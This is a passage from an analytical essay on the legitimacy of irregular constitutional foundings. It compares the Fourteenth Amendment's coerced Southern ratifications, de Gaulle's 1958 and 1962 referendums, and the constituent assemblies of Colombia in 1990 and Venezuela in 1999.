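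This is probably the safest argument for the amendment's legal validity, because it doesn't require showing that Congress behaved properly. But it would also validate much else, including any ratification by a legislature that a general appointed after occupying a state capital. The comparison with treaties is also imperfect. One reason to let a de facto government bind its state is that foreigners need to deal with somebody and cannot investigate every coup. Congress, however, had itself set up the governments whose ratifications it accepted. International law has also changed since then. The Vienna Convention of 1969 makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by unlawful force, although Harrison can fairly say that the law of 1868 applies.

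Harrison admits that this defence leaves something out. In a passage Colby quotes, he says the Republicans "got away with something Article V probably was supposed to prevent".

Ackerman goes further and treats the breach of Article V as part of his case. In his theory of constitutional moments, the elections of 1866 and 1868 showed that a mobilized people supported the change, and the South eventually acquiesced. The 1866 election is strong evidence of Northern opinion, because voters knew the amendment was at stake, but it is no evidence of opinion in the ten states that elected no one to Congress that year. Those readmitted to Congress by the 1868 election did vote in it, but Crum attributes Ulysses Grant's popular-vote majority to Black Southerners, whom Congress had enfranchised the year before. Ackerman therefore still needs a reason to treat the new electorate as the people. Amar adds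 that the Republicans never claimed to be acting outside Article V, so Ackerman defends them on a ground they would have rejected.

### Who was coerced

The Southern legislatures that refused to ratify the amendment in 1866 and early 1867 answered only to white voters, while those that ratified it in 1868 answered to a much wider electorate. This weakens the claim, often made by the amendment's opponents, that the South was a people forced to vote against its will. Upham reports that Black men were a majority of the new electorate across the ten states, and more than 60% of it in Alabama, Louisiana and South Carolina. Between 70% and 90% of them turned out, despite terrorist violence against them. He argues that if they had stayed home, the conventions would have lacked enough support to establish the new governments, and the amendment would have stopped at 23 ratifications.

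In these states, Congress took the decision away from an all-white electorate and told the new legislatures what to decide.

The first is much easier to defend. White Southerners lost the power to decide alone whether their states would ratify an amendment about the rights of people they did not allow to vote. They had no obvious right to that power, and it is odd to say that removing it injured "the people" of South Carolina, most of whom gained by it.

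Black men joined the electorate, but Congress excluded some former Confederates, more than 47,000 in five states by one count, and women still could not vote. Many other white men refused to register or stayed away from the polls, some out of contempt for sharing a polling place with Black men and some because they thought the result was settled. Colby says Congress replaced one form of disenfranchisement with another, though he calls the old one morally reprehensible and the new one morally understandable.

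He also thinks the amendment was unlikely to have won a fair vote of all Southern men, because few white Southerners supported it and Black residents were a majority in only two or three states. But the count is closer than he suggests. If every Southern man had voted, with all Black voters in favour and nearly all white voters against, South Carolina and Mississippi would have ratified, for a total of 25 states. Black residents were almost half the population in Alabama, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, so a small share of white votes could have carried those four states and brought the total to 29. If Ohio and New Jersey were free to withdraw, the total would have been 27. Population is only a rough guide to votes, and a fair election might have gone either way.

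The second kind of pressure is harder to excuse. A legislature that refused to ratify in 1868 would have left its state under military government and without seats in Congress. These ratifications fail the private-law test that a principal must be free to refuse, whether the legislators were Black or white. Ackerman himself points out that the threat was aimed at the new biracial governments, since the all-white ones were already gone.

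The threat may also have been unnecessary. Harrison thinks Congress "had done the real work" when it brought the new governments into being, and events a year later partly support him. When Congress proposed the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869, most Southern states were back in Congress, and Crum shows that those states ratified it without any such condition. Their legislatures would very probably have ratified the Fourteenth freely too. The exception is Georgia, whose legislature expelled its Black members after readmission and refused to ratify the Fifteenth Amendment. Congress then excluded the state again until it ratified. Georgia matters because the full count needs it if the withdrawals are valid.

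The Republicans had a good answer to the charge that they had silenced the South, because far more Southerners could now vote. But they made that answer much harder to prove by requiring Southern states to ratify the amendment before regaining representation in Congress. Founders who enlarge the electorate should be willing to let the new voters reject their proposal, because otherwise nobody can distinguish them from founders who chose the voters to suit themselves. The Republicans could say that the risk was too great, since freed people faced the Black Codes and armed violence if the amendment failed. That necessity may well justify the condition, but it does not turn the resulting votes into free consent.

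### Later acceptance and symbolic votes

Colby concludes that the amendment lacked popular consent when it was adopted, because much of the population understood roughly what it would do, opposed it and had to accept it anyway. In his view, its authority today comes from its moral force and nearly universal support, and he does not think judges should stop enforcing it. He is arguing against originalism, the theory that judges should apply the Constitution with the meaning it had when it was adopted. Many originalists say judges must follow that meaning because a supermajority of the people chose it. If no supermajority chose the amendment in 1868, that argument fails for the part of the Constitution that judges use most often against the states.

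He seems right about the supermajority, although his account leans heavily on what white Southerners thought. His evidence of present support is also indirect. He cites a 1994 poll in which 87% of Americans approved of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision against segregated schools. The poll shows approval of what the Supreme Court has done with the amendment, which is what he has to show, but an originalist would distinguish that from approval of the amendment itself.

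Acceptance came slowly. The Democratic Party promised in 1872 not to reopen the questions that the Reconstruction amendments had settled, but in 1957 Georgia's legislature asked Congress to declare the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments void. In 1968 the Utah Supreme Court argued in a prisoner's case, *Dyett v. Turner*, that the Fourteenth had never been validly adopted, though it did not rule the amendment void. Crum wrote in 2022 that no one seriously proposes to strike the Reconstruction amendments from the Constitution.

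Several states have meanwhile tried to correct their own records. Gabriel Chin and Anjali Abraham collected these votes in a 2008 article, and Colby sets them out:

| State | Position in the 1860s | Later vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Rejected | Ratified in 1901 |
| California | Deadlocked | Ratified in 1959 |
| Maryland | Rejected | Ratified in 1959 |
| Oregon | Ratified, then withdrew | Restored in 1973 |
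| Kentucky | Rejected | Ratified in 1976 |
| New Jersey | Ratified, then withdrew | Restored in 2003 |
| Ohio | Ratified, then withdrew | Restored in 2003 |

Without the ten states that ratified under the Reconstruction Acts, these votes bring the total to 27, one short of the 28 needed in 1868. Thirteen states have since joined the Union and accepted the Constitution on joining. Adding them gives 40 of 50, which exceeds the modern threshold of 38.

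Colby doubts that ratification votes spread over more than a century establish popular consent, because they do not show that a supermajority agreed at any one time. The Supreme Court said something similar in 1921, although the Twenty-seventh Amendment, proposed in 1789, took effect in 1992. The meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment had also changed by 1959, when Maryland and California ratified it to express support for *Brown* rather than for what voters had understood in 1868.

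The votes had no legal consequences either. A legislator in 2003 was free to vote as she chose in a way that a Georgia legislator in 1868 was not, but only because equal protection would remain law either way. And none of the seven states in the table had been under military government. The later votes therefore show the consent of states that had always been free to refuse, not of the ten whose consent was in doubt. They are decent evidence that former opponents have come to accept the amendment, and they fit the modest claim that an order can gain support from the day people endorse it.

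The Supreme Court has never accepted that the Reconstruction amendments needed later acquiescence to become valid. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of women's suffrage suggested that the Fifteenth Amendment had been a war measure "validated by acquiescence" and so could not serve as a precedent for the Nineteenth. The Court refused to consider this and treated the Fifteenth as properly adopted from the beginning.

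## De Gaulle's Fifth Republic and the referendum of 1958

In 1958 the French parliament gave up its power to draft a constitution because it feared an army that had stopped obeying the government. The Southern legislatures that ratified in 1868 were also under military pressure, but from an army that obeyed Congress. The French parliament handed over its power through a law that more or less followed the existing amendment rules, and voters then approved the new constitution by four to one. Although the founders of the Fifth Republic owed their chance to a threat of force, they therefore had a better legal case than the delegates in Philadelphia.

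### From Algiers to the investiture

By May 1958 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than three years, and the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime of 1946, had gone through some twenty governments. On 13 May the National Assembly was due to vote on a new prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, whom many European settlers in Algeria suspected of wanting to negotiate. A crowd stormed the government's headquarters in Algiers. General Jacques Massu took charge of a Committee of Public Safety there, which called for the return of Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader of the Free French, who had been out of office since 1946. Two days later de Gaulle announced that he was ready to assume the powers of the Republic, without condemning the rising.

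The Assembly confirmed Pflimlin, but he could not make the army obey him. On 24 May paratroopers from Algeria took Corsica without resistance. The officers' next plan, Operation Resurrection, was to seize Paris and bring de Gaulle to power. An envoy from the Algiers command briefed de Gaulle on 28 May, and historians still dispute whether he encouraged the plan or only listened. Pflimlin resigned that day. On 29 May President René Coty told parliament that he would resign too unless it accepted de Gaulle, and the army called off the operation.

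The Assembly made de Gaulle prime minister on 1 June by 329 votes to 224. The Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du dimanche 1 juin 1958* (1958) records deputies on both sides saying that they were not free. The former prime minister Pierre Mendès France refused to vote under the threat of a military coup. He called the Assembly's consent "vitiated", the legal term for consent spoiled by duress or fraud, and complained that censorship still hid the preparations for civil war from the public. Jean Masson, who voted for de Gaulle, agreed about the duress. But Pflimlin had won 408 votes in his last test in the Assembly and still could not govern, so Masson thought that refusing de Gaulle would leave France with nothing, and perhaps with a civil war. François Mitterrand, who voted against, said that the deputies would be giving de Gaulle legal authority for powers he already held through the use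 of force.

Masson's vote was not free consent by the standards of private law, and he didn't pretend it was, but it may still have been the right vote.

Unlike most opponents of a founding, Mendès France also said in advance what could change his mind. De Gaulle would have to remove the fascist danger, restore liberties, restore discipline in the army, and stamp out torture. He would represent legitimacy "then, but only then", and by legitimacy Mendès France meant something deeper than correct votes and procedures.

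### Changing the rule for changing the constitution

Under Article 90 of the 1946 constitution, the Assembly began a revision by passing a resolution that stated what would be revised. This required an absolute majority of its members. The Assembly had to pass the resolution again after at least three months, unless the upper house, the Council of the Republic, also adopted it by an absolute majority. The Assembly then drafted a bill, which went through parliament like an ordinary law. The bill then went to a referendum, unless it had won two-thirds of the Assembly or three-fifths of each house.

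In 1955 both houses had resolved to revise several articles, including Article 90 itself, but they had never finished the work. Rather than starting again, De Gaulle's government used that resolution to introduce a bill that let it draft the new constitution and put the text straight to a referendum.

An Assembly committee tried to keep a role for parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du lundi 2 juin 1958* (1958) records that the committee voted 24 to 17 to give both houses three months to examine the draft constitution, although the government could still go to a referendum if they rejected it. De Gaulle replied that he could not carry his responsibilities beyond that night if the deputies insisted, and they dropped the idea. Earlier that day they had voted 322 to 232 to let him legislate by decree for six months.

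The resulting law of 3 June, which the Université de Valenciennes' *Droit constitutionnel* reprints, set five conditions for the new text:

- All power had to come from universal suffrage, directly or through elected bodies.
- The executive and the legislature had to be effectively separate.
- The government had to answer to parliament.
- The courts had to stay independent, so that they could protect the liberties in the Declaration of 1789 and the preamble of 1946.
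- The constitution had to provide for relations with the peoples associated with France, which mostly meant the colonies.

The government also had to consult a committee with two-thirds of its members chosen by parliament, and then the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser and highest administrative court. But parliament no longer voted on the text.

The law was probably valid. Both houses passed it by well over three-fifths of the votes cast, so it arguably needed no referendum of its own. Chabrot (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas une Ve République*, argues that it amended Article 90 without giving away constituent power, since the people still had the final decision. However, parliament had agreed in 1955 to revise the amendment procedure, not to suspend it for one particular government. The 1946 constitution also prohibited any revision while foreign troops occupied part of metropolitan France.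 Rebel paratroopers held Corsica on 3 June, but they were French, so this ban did not apply. Its drafters had been thinking of the German invasion and had not foreseen a threat from the French army.

The government may also have exceeded its mandate. Under the law of 3 June, it was to revise the constitution of 1946, but it produced a separate document with its own name and date. Chabrot concedes that this could look like exceeding the mandate, and calls it a "semantic coup d'état". But he argues that the document is legally just a very thorough revision, because it kept an elected president, two houses and a government answerable to parliament. He concludes that France never had a Fifth Republic. The official wording gives him some support. According to the opening formula of Legifrance's *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958* (1958), the government proposed a "constitutional law" in accordance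 with the law of 3 June.

Madison made a similar argument when he challenged his critics to say when alteration becomes replacement. De Gaulle's ministers had a stronger case than Madison, because the June law had already changed the procedure and did not limit how much of the old text they could replace.

### The precedent of July 1940

The awkward precedent was the vote of 10 July 1940, when parliament met at Vichy after France's defeat by Germany and agreed by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government issue a new constitution. The next day Pétain gave himself almost all the powers of the state and sent parliament home. He never held the vote that was supposed to ratify his constitution. In August 1944 de Gaulle's provisional government declared the delegation void, along with everything Pétain had enacted under it, on the ground that the Republic had never ceased to exist in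 law. It also barred most of the members who had voted for the delegation from standing for election.

The far-right lawyer Jean-Louis Tixier-Vignancour, back in the Assembly in 1958, said he was astonished that de Gaulle, who had punished him for delegating constituent power in 1940, was now asking him to do it again. The former prime minister Edgar Faure, who had worked for de Gaulle's wartime committee in Algiers, answered that a referendum returned the power to the people, whereas the 1940 plan had left ratification to assemblies that the new constitution would itself create. Tixier-Vignancour correctly pointed out that Faure was describing a draft. The final text of 1940 had promised ratification "by the Nation". Paul Ramadier, another former prime minister, gave a better answer when he said that Pétain's constitutional acts had taken effect without any vote.

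The laws of 1940 and June 1958 were closer on paper than de Gaulle's supporters wanted to admit. Each took the drafting away from a frightened parliament and provided for a later popular vote. The 1958 law set more conditions than the 1940 law, which required only that the constitution guarantee the rights of "work, family and fatherland". The old constitution also stayed in force while the government drafted the new one, and Coty remained president until January 1959. But the most important difference is that de Gaulle held the vote, within four months, and Pétain never did. The deputies who trusted de Gaulle on 2 June could not know that he would, so they relied on his record of having already restored the Republic once.

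### What a No would have meant

The referendum took place on 28 September 1958. Metropolitan France voted in favour by 17.7 million to 4.6 million. Voters overseas, including those in Algeria and the African colonies, also took part, and 82.6% of all votes were Yes.

| Place | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan France | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| Ivory Coast | 99.99% | 97.6% |
| Senegal | 97.6% | 80.7% |
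| French Sudan (now Mali) | 97.5% | 45.4% |
| Gabon | 92.6% | 78.7% |
| Niger | 78% | 37% |
| Guinea | 5% | 85% |

These voters were answering the same question, but a No had different consequences depending on where they lived.

In metropolitan France, a No would legally have left the constitution of 1946 in force. Chabrot reports that the deputies expected to return to the ordinary amendment procedure if de Gaulle's attempt failed. The practical result is less clear. When the committee's rapporteur asked on 2 June where a No would leave the country, de Gaulle, who spoke next, did not answer. He would probably have resigned, and the army would then have faced a parliament that had already given way to it once. A voter who disliked the new constitution could therefore sensibly vote for it. De Gaulle had not created this military threat, but those who had created it had called for him to take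 power, and he had not disowned them.

But metropolitan voters could vote No without personal danger. Mitterrand, Mendès France and the Communist Party campaigned against the constitution, which makes the result much better evidence of opinion than the votes held under military rule in Chile in 1980 and Turkey in 1982. Many people probably wanted both de Gaulle and an end to weak governments, and would have voted Yes without any threat, though the figures cannot show how many.

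In Algeria, the army organized the vote and reported about 96% in favour. The nationalists had called for a boycott. Algerians could not vote for independence, because France treated Algeria as part of its own territory.

The colonies south of the Sahara did have that choice. A territory that voted Yes would join the French Community, in which it would govern itself while France kept control of defence, foreign policy and the currency. A territory that voted No would become independent at once and lose French support. As under Article VII of the US Constitution, the new constitution would bind only those who accepted it.

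Guinea was the only territory to vote No. De Gaulle visited its capital, Conakry, on 25 August, and the territory's leader, Ahmed Sékou Touré, told him that Guineans preferred poverty in freedom to wealth in slavery. De Gaulle answered that Guinea could have independence by voting No, and that France would not stand in the way but there would be consequences. Guineans cast about 1,136,000 No votes, more than half of all those cast outside metropolitan France, and about 57,000 Yes votes. The country became independent on 2 October.

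France then cut off its aid and withdrew most of its administrators, teachers and doctors within weeks. Departing officials took files and equipment and destroyed some of what they left. In December France abstained when the UN Security Council recommended Guinea for membership. After Guinea introduced its own currency in 1960, the French secret service flooded the country with forged banknotes and armed Touré's opponents, as its former Africa chief, Maurice Robert, later acknowledged. Touré got help from Ghana and the Soviet bloc. He went on to build a brutal dictatorship, which French hostility explains at most in part.

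Guinea's voters had a power that Rhode Island's lacked in 1788, because their refusal took effect and they never had to vote on the question again. But France had attached serious consequences to refusing. The reprisals came too late to influence voters elsewhere, who had only de Gaulle's warning. In Niger, the French governor also worked against Djibo Bakary, the head of the local government, who campaigned for a No. The governor had the support of the colonial administration and many chiefs. Fewer than four in ten registered voters in Niger took part.

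The consequences of voting no in 1958 were also France's choice. In 1960 France amended the constitution so that states could become independent without leaving the Community. All the Community's African members became independent that year, some inside it and some outside, and most kept French aid. France could presumably have offered the same terms in 1958. The 97.6% yes vote in Senegal is therefore very weak evidence of whether the Senegalese thought France had a right to govern them.

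### The referendum of 1962

The 1958 constitution had some 80,000 local and national officials elect the president. In 1962 de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly. The Assemblée nationale's *La révision de la Constitution* explains that under Article 89, both houses have to pass an amendment in the same terms. The Senate would have refused, so de Gaulle used Article 11. Its original wording, printed in the Journal officiel (1958), allowed the president to put to a referendum "any bill" on the organization of public authorities. The Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 4 octobre 1962* (1962) quotes his argument that this obviously covered the way the president was elected, and that sovereignty belonged to the people above all in constitutional matters.

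Most lawyers disagreed, since Article 89 would have little point if a president could avoid it whenever parliament objected. So did the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws. It voted seven to two, with one abstention, to approve a note to de Gaulle expressing its complete opposition to the procedure (Association Henri Capitant, 2022). The Assembly brought down the government in protest, but on 28 October 62% of voters approved the change.

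Gaston Monnerville, the president of the Senate, asked the Constitutional Council to review the law. *Séance du 3 novembre 1962* (Conseil constitutionnel, 1962) records that he had announced before the referendum that he would do so. On 6 November the Council ruled by six votes to four that it had no jurisdiction, and Monnerville said that it had just committed suicide. The Council reasoned that it could review only laws passed by parliament, not those that the people adopted by referendum, which were "the direct expression of national sovereignty".

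The Council held that it could not say whether there had been a breach, not that the vote had cured one. The law stood either way, but the difference matters to anyone who cites the decision as a court's approval of the 1962 procedure. Revue politique reports that the Council kept to this position in 1992. Around that time, a bill in the Sénat proposed that the Council check such laws before the referendum. This would be sensible, since judges can hardly be expected to overrule millions of voters so soon after a vote.

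The 1962 vote was in one way better evidence of consent than the 1958 vote, because the Algerian war had ended and a No was unlikely to bring a military coup. De Gaulle threatened to resign if he did not get a solid majority, but a politician is entitled to do that.

### Opponents in office

In *Le Coup d'État permanent* (1964), Mitterrand argued that de Gaulle had taken power by a coup and kept governing in the same spirit, by concentrating authority in himself. He compared the regime to a dictatorship. In 1965 Mitterrand ran for president under the election rule he had opposed, and won 45% of the vote in the second round.

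De Gaulle lost a referendum on regional government and the Senate in April 1969 and resigned the next day. This was the first clear proof that voters could reject the founder and have their decision hold. In Ackerman's terms, it also tested whether the constitution could outlast a charismatic leader, and the constitution survived his departure.

Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 and kept the constitution. He said the institutions had not been made with him in mind but suited him well. In 1988 he accepted that Article 11 had become a legitimate way to amend the constitution, because the people had approved the practice.

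Mitterrand's conversion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the constitution had given him a very powerful office for seven years, and people often come to like a power once they hold it. The transfer of power in 1981 is more telling. After 23 years of government by the Gaullists and their allies, the centre-right president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, lost to Mitterrand and handed over the office. In 1986 the right won the parliamentary elections, and Mitterrand appointed its leader, Jacques Chirac, as prime minister. During this "cohabitation", Chirac ran domestic policy with the support of parliament, while Mitterrand kept a large role in defence and foreign affairs. The third condition of the June law, that the government must answer to parliament, now constrained a president who would have preferred another government.

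The 1958 referendum gave the constitution legal force and showed that most voters in metropolitan France preferred it to whatever they expected if it were rejected. It could not show that the new rulers would ever let their opponents win, which people learned only when power changed hands peacefully in 1981. But peaceful changes of power did not make the National Assembly's vote of 1 June 1958 any freer, and they did nothing for the voters of Niger.

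De Gaulle met some of Mendès France's conditions. He faced down a second army revolt in Algiers in April 1961. Two of its leaders, Generals Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, had also led the first. Political liberties in metropolitan France largely survived, though the army continued to torture prisoners in Algeria until the war ended. Mendès France never accepted the new institutions.

Some writers still call the Fifth Republic's origin a coup. The journalist Christophe Nick used the phrase "democratic coup d'état" in the title of a 1998 book. Chabrot replies that the old regime never fell, because Coty appointed de Gaulle and the existing houses of parliament voted for him. Chabrot is right about the legal procedure, but Masson's speech shows that deputies could follow it fully and still be voting out of fear of the paratroopers. "Coup" seems a fair description of how de Gaulle became prime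 minister. It fits the constitution less well, since metropolitan voters could campaign and vote against it, and later used it to remove the people who had written it. The officers who forced the change did not get what they wanted, because de Gaulle accepted Algerian independence in 1962.

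## Constituent assemblies outside the amendment rules in Colombia and Venezuela

The supreme courts of Colombia in 1990 and Venezuela in 1999 allowed constituent assemblies, which voters elect to write a new constitution, although neither country's constitution provided for one and both gave Congress a decisive part in any amendment. The judges appealed to the people's constituent power. They ruled before anyone had drafted a new constitution, whereas the French Constitutional Council in 1962 had declined to judge an irregular change that voters had already approved. Rival parties have taken turns in office under Colombia's new constitution, while in Venezuela a single movement took over the state.

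The Venezuelan lawyer Brewer Carías (2007), in *Constitution Making process in defraudation to the Constitution*, considers the Colombian and Venezuelan assemblies a new kind of founding in Latin America. Earlier assemblies usually followed a coup or a civil war, when the old constitution had already fallen. In these two countries, the old constitutions were still in force, and judges interpreted them in a way that let voters replace them.

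### Colombia's seventh ballot

Colombia's amendment rule came from an irregular vote. In December 1957 a military junta held a plebiscite that the constitution did not provide for, and voters approved a clause under which only Congress could make future amendments. In 1977 Congress tried to let an assembly make some of the amendments, but the Supreme Court struck the plan down, ruling that Congress could not hand its power to another body. The Court annulled another large reform in 1981.

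In August 1989, during a campaign of bombings and assassinations by drug traffickers, gunmen murdered Luis Carlos Galán, Colombia's leading presidential candidate. University students responded by proposing a direct vote on calling a constituent assembly. The elections of 11 March 1990 used six official ballots, so the students urged people to add a seventh in support of the assembly. Officials did not count the seventh ballots, and nobody can now verify the organizers' claim of about two million.

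President Virgilio Barco then ordered officials to count votes for and against an assembly at the presidential election on 27 May. He used state-of-siege powers, in force since 1984, which let the government suspend ordinary laws but not amend the constitution. The Supreme Court allowed the count, and about 5 million people voted for an assembly and 230,000 against.

César Gaviria, who won the presidency that day, negotiated the terms with the main parties, including the political movement of the M-19, a guerrilla group that had laid down its arms in March. In August he issued another state-of-siege decree, which called a vote for 9 December on whether to convene the assembly and who should sit in it. The decree limited the assembly to a list of subjects the parties had agreed on.

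### The ruling of 9 October 1990

The Supreme Court upheld most of Gaviria's decree by 14 votes to 12. Under the state of siege, a decree had to help restore public order. The majority thought this one did, reasoning that the existing institutions could no longer contain the violence and that ignoring the May vote would make matters worse.

On the remaining issue, the rule of 1957, the majority held that amendment rules bind Congress and the other bodies that a constitution creates, but not the nation that created the constitution. *How the Institution of the Constituent Power Was Legally Responsible*, a study of the Colombian process, attributes to this ruling a passage on the nation's "moral and political power", and argues that the concept of constituent power decisively supported the public's demands. The majority also reasoned that if no law can limit the nation, a presidential decree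 cannot limit the nation's assembly, so the Court struck out the agreed list of subjects.

The Court had a fair point about 1957, when voters reserved amendments to Congress. It would be odd if voters could never reverse that decision. But the Court treated the assembly as if it were the people. About 36% of registered voters had voted for an assembly in May, and the question they answered did not mention unlimited powers. They might well have preferred the limited assembly that the parties had negotiated.

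David Landau, an American scholar of constitution-making, defends the result on narrower grounds in I-CONnect's *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America*. He thinks constituent power was probably Colombia's only way out of a deep crisis, because a broad consensus for a new constitution already existed and the old Supreme Court's doctrine had kept the regime from changing. This is a persuasive case for change but a weaker one for the method, because the judges could have overruled their own 1978 decision and let Congress authorize an assembly. That would have been slower, and Congress might have refused, but it would have removed the obstacle the Court had created.

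### An assembly without a majority

Only 26% of registered voters took part on 9 December. They elected 70 members from a single national constituency by proportional representation. The Liberals won 25 seats, the M-19's party 19, and a conservative movement under Álvaro Gómez 11, so no party could write the constitution alone. Smaller groups won the other 15, two of which went to Indigenous members. The government added four seats, two of them non-voting, for other guerrilla groups that were disarming. Gómez, whom the M-19 had kidnapped in 1988, presided jointly with the M-19's leader, Antonio Navarro, and a Liberal, Horacio Serpa.

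The FARC, the largest guerrilla group, did not take part in the assembly, and the army attacked its headquarters on the day of the election. The members also worked under pressure from drug traffickers, who had been killing people to obtain a ban on the extradition of Colombians. The assembly voted for the ban on 19 June 1991, and the trafficker Pablo Escobar surrendered the same day.

The Colombian delegates also went beyond drafting a constitution. They declared their acts immune from judicial review and agreed with Gaviria to cut short the term of the Congress elected in March 1990. But they barred themselves from standing in the election that followed, so they could not take the vacant seats.

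The constitution took effect in July 1991 without a referendum. In private-law terms, the voters of December 1990 had given the assembly something like a general power of attorney, but they never ratified what it did. When opponents challenged the constitution in 1992, the new Constitutional Court declined, as judges in France had, to rule on whether it was valid. The Court held in *C-544/92* (1992) that it would abuse its power if it exercised functions that the people had not given it, and that nobody could challenge the constitution or its promulgation in court.

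### Venezuela's rulings of January 1999

Hugo Chávez, a former lieutenant-colonel who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 after promising a constituent assembly. Under the 1961 constitution, both houses of Congress had to approve any amendment or general reform, and his allies held only about a third of the seats. The main account of what followed, Brewer-Carías's *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process*, is well informed but not neutral, because he sat in the assembly as one of its few opponents and campaigned against its constitution.

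On 19 January 1999, two weeks before Chávez took office, Venezuela's Supreme Court held in two rulings that the country could hold a referendum on a constituent assembly. The court set out the theory of constituent power at some length but did not say whether Congress had to amend the constitution first, which was the petitioners' main question.

Chávez took this as permission. On his first day in office he called a referendum that would have let him alone decide how the assembly was chosen, how it worked and how long it lasted. The Court then ruled that voters had to decide on these terms, and that the assembly would have no "original" power, meaning power above the existing constitution. Brewer-Carías thinks these limits came too late. He seems right, since the Court could have demanded them in January as a condition of letting the process begin, but it tried to impose them only in the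 spring, after it had already made the assembly possible.

### How two-thirds of the vote became 94% of the seats

On 25 April, voters approved the assembly and its electoral rules in a referendum with a turnout of about 38%. Of the assembly's 131 members, 104 would come from the states and the federal district, 24 from a national constituency, and three from Indigenous peoples. Voters chose individual candidates. In a state with ten seats, each voter could support ten people, and the ten with the most votes won.

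This system favors blocs that vote for the same candidates. If 60% of voters in that state support the same ten candidates and the other 40% support another ten, the first group wins every seat. If the opposition spreads its votes over thirty or forty candidates, a bloc much smaller than 60% can win every seat. Chávez toured the country with lists of candidates to vote for. For the national seats, where each voter had ten votes, he gave ten names to the east of the country and ten others to the west, so that his supporters would elect twenty people instead of ten.

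In the July 1999 election for Venezuela's constituent assembly, Hugo Chávez's candidates won 65.8% of the vote and 123 of the 131 seats (94%). The three Indigenous members also sided with him, which left five opponents.

| Date | What voters decided | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, March 1990 | Unofficial call for an assembly | Not counted | About 2 million papers, by the organizers' claim |
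| Colombia, May 1990 | Whether to have an assembly | About 43% | About 5 million for, 230,000 against |
| Colombia, December 1990 | Whether to convene it, and its members | 26% | Over 95% for; largest party won 25 of 70 seats |
| Colombia, July 1991 | No vote on the constitution | – | – |
| Venezuela, April 1999 | Whether to have an assembly, and its rules | 38% | 82% for |
| Venezuela, July 1999 | Its members | 46% | Chávez's candidates won 66% of votes and 123 of 131 seats |
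| Venezuela, December 1999 | The constitution | 44% | 72% for |

### Original power

The assembly met in August and gave itself the original power that the Court had denied it, declaring in its rules of procedure that it could limit or abolish the powers of existing institutions. It created an emergency commission to intervene in the courts. It also suspended municipal elections and shut down most of the work of Congress, which voters had elected only the previous November.

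When the Supreme Court accepted the emergency commission in August, the Court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned and said that the Court had committed suicide to avoid murder. In October the remaining judges upheld the assembly's measures and recognized it as above the constitution. The assembly replaced nearly all of them two months later.

Venezuela's constituent assembly wrote the constitution in a hurry. Twenty commissions produced almost 800 draft articles in September, another commission had two weeks to combine them, and the full assembly debated the result for 22 days. On 15 December, 72% of voters approved it. A No vote would legally have kept the 1961 constitution in force, but the assembly already controlled or had sidelined the institutions that would have had to apply it.

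A week or so later, the assembly issued a decree on the transition to the new order, without a referendum. It abolished Congress and appointed an interim legislature, new judges, electoral officials, a prosecutor and a comptroller. Under the constitution that voters had just approved, committees with members from civil society were supposed to nominate people for most of these posts. The new Supreme Tribunal, whose judges had been appointed under the decree, then upheld it.

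The December vote cannot justify the decree, because the assembly issued it afterwards. If anything, the voters had rejected it in advance by approving a different way of filling those offices.

### The case for the Venezuelan process

Brewer-Carías calls the Venezuelan assembly's conduct a coup d'état, but its defenders can point out that Venezuelans voted three times in 1999, including on the finished text, while Colombians never voted on theirs. About 32% of registered Venezuelan voters approved the constitution in December, whereas no more than 26% of Colombians had taken part in choosing their assembly. Judged by popular votes, the Venezuelan founding has the stronger claim to legitimacy.

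The legal scholar Joshua Braver argues more broadly, in I-CONnect's *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, that citizens saw these congresses as corrupt tools of entrenched interests and therefore as the problem a new constitution had to fix. On his account, only an elected assembly had the standing to write one, and because the existing constitutions did not provide for an assembly, it could meet only illegally.

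Braver's argument fits Colombia better than Venezuela. Venezuela's old parties had failed, and Brewer-Carías himself blames their leaders for clinging to the status quo after the coup attempts of 1992. But Congress was newly elected, and Chávez, who had won 60% of the vote, could have asked it to amend the constitution and create an assembly. He didn't try, so nobody knows whether it would have agreed. Braver's argument also supports only the calling of an assembly, and doesn't extend to letting it dismiss the judges.

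### Why the results differed

*The Difference Power Diffusion Makes* compares the two cases and attributes their different outcomes to how widely power was spread. The evidence mostly supports this. Colombia's drafters had to bargain because no group had a majority, while Chávez's supporters could ignore everyone else.

The electoral system explains only part of the contrast, because Colombia's voters were themselves divided. Under proportional representation, 65.8% of the vote would have given Chávez's candidates about 84 of the 128 ordinary seats, or 87 votes out of 131 with the Indigenous members. They could still have passed anything by simple majority, but would have fallen one vote short of two-thirds. Proportional representation would therefore have protected the opposition only if the assembly had also needed a two-thirds vote.

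Legal limits explain little of the difference between the two assemblies. Colombia's judges removed the limits that the parties had agreed, while Venezuela's judges tried to impose some. Politics restrained the Colombian assembly, mainly because its members needed one another's votes. The Venezuelan assembly had the president's support, which left nobody to enforce a court order against it.

Later courts in the two countries behaved very differently. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have let a popular president, Álvaro Uribe, run for a third term, and he left office. But the ruling may have been as much a result of dispersed power as a cause of it. The president, the existing high courts and the inspector general had all helped choose Colombia's first Constitutional Court, while the Venezuelan assembly appointed the new Supreme Tribunal by itself.

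Who governed next also matters. The Colombian constitution at first banned presidential re-election altogether. The old Liberal Party won the congressional election of October 1991, the M-19's vote soon collapsed, and a Conservative won the presidency in 1998. Chávez's constitution gave him a longer term and allowed one immediate re-election, and he ruled until he died in 2013. He lost a referendum in December 2007 on a reform that would have made Venezuela a socialist state, but he won another in 2009 that removed term limits.

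Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Chávez also had a long rise in oil prices to pay for his programme, and Colombia had no equivalent. Dispersed power could explain the other differences, and a single dominant leader might have found a way around almost any assembly.

### Doubts about constituent power as a doctrine

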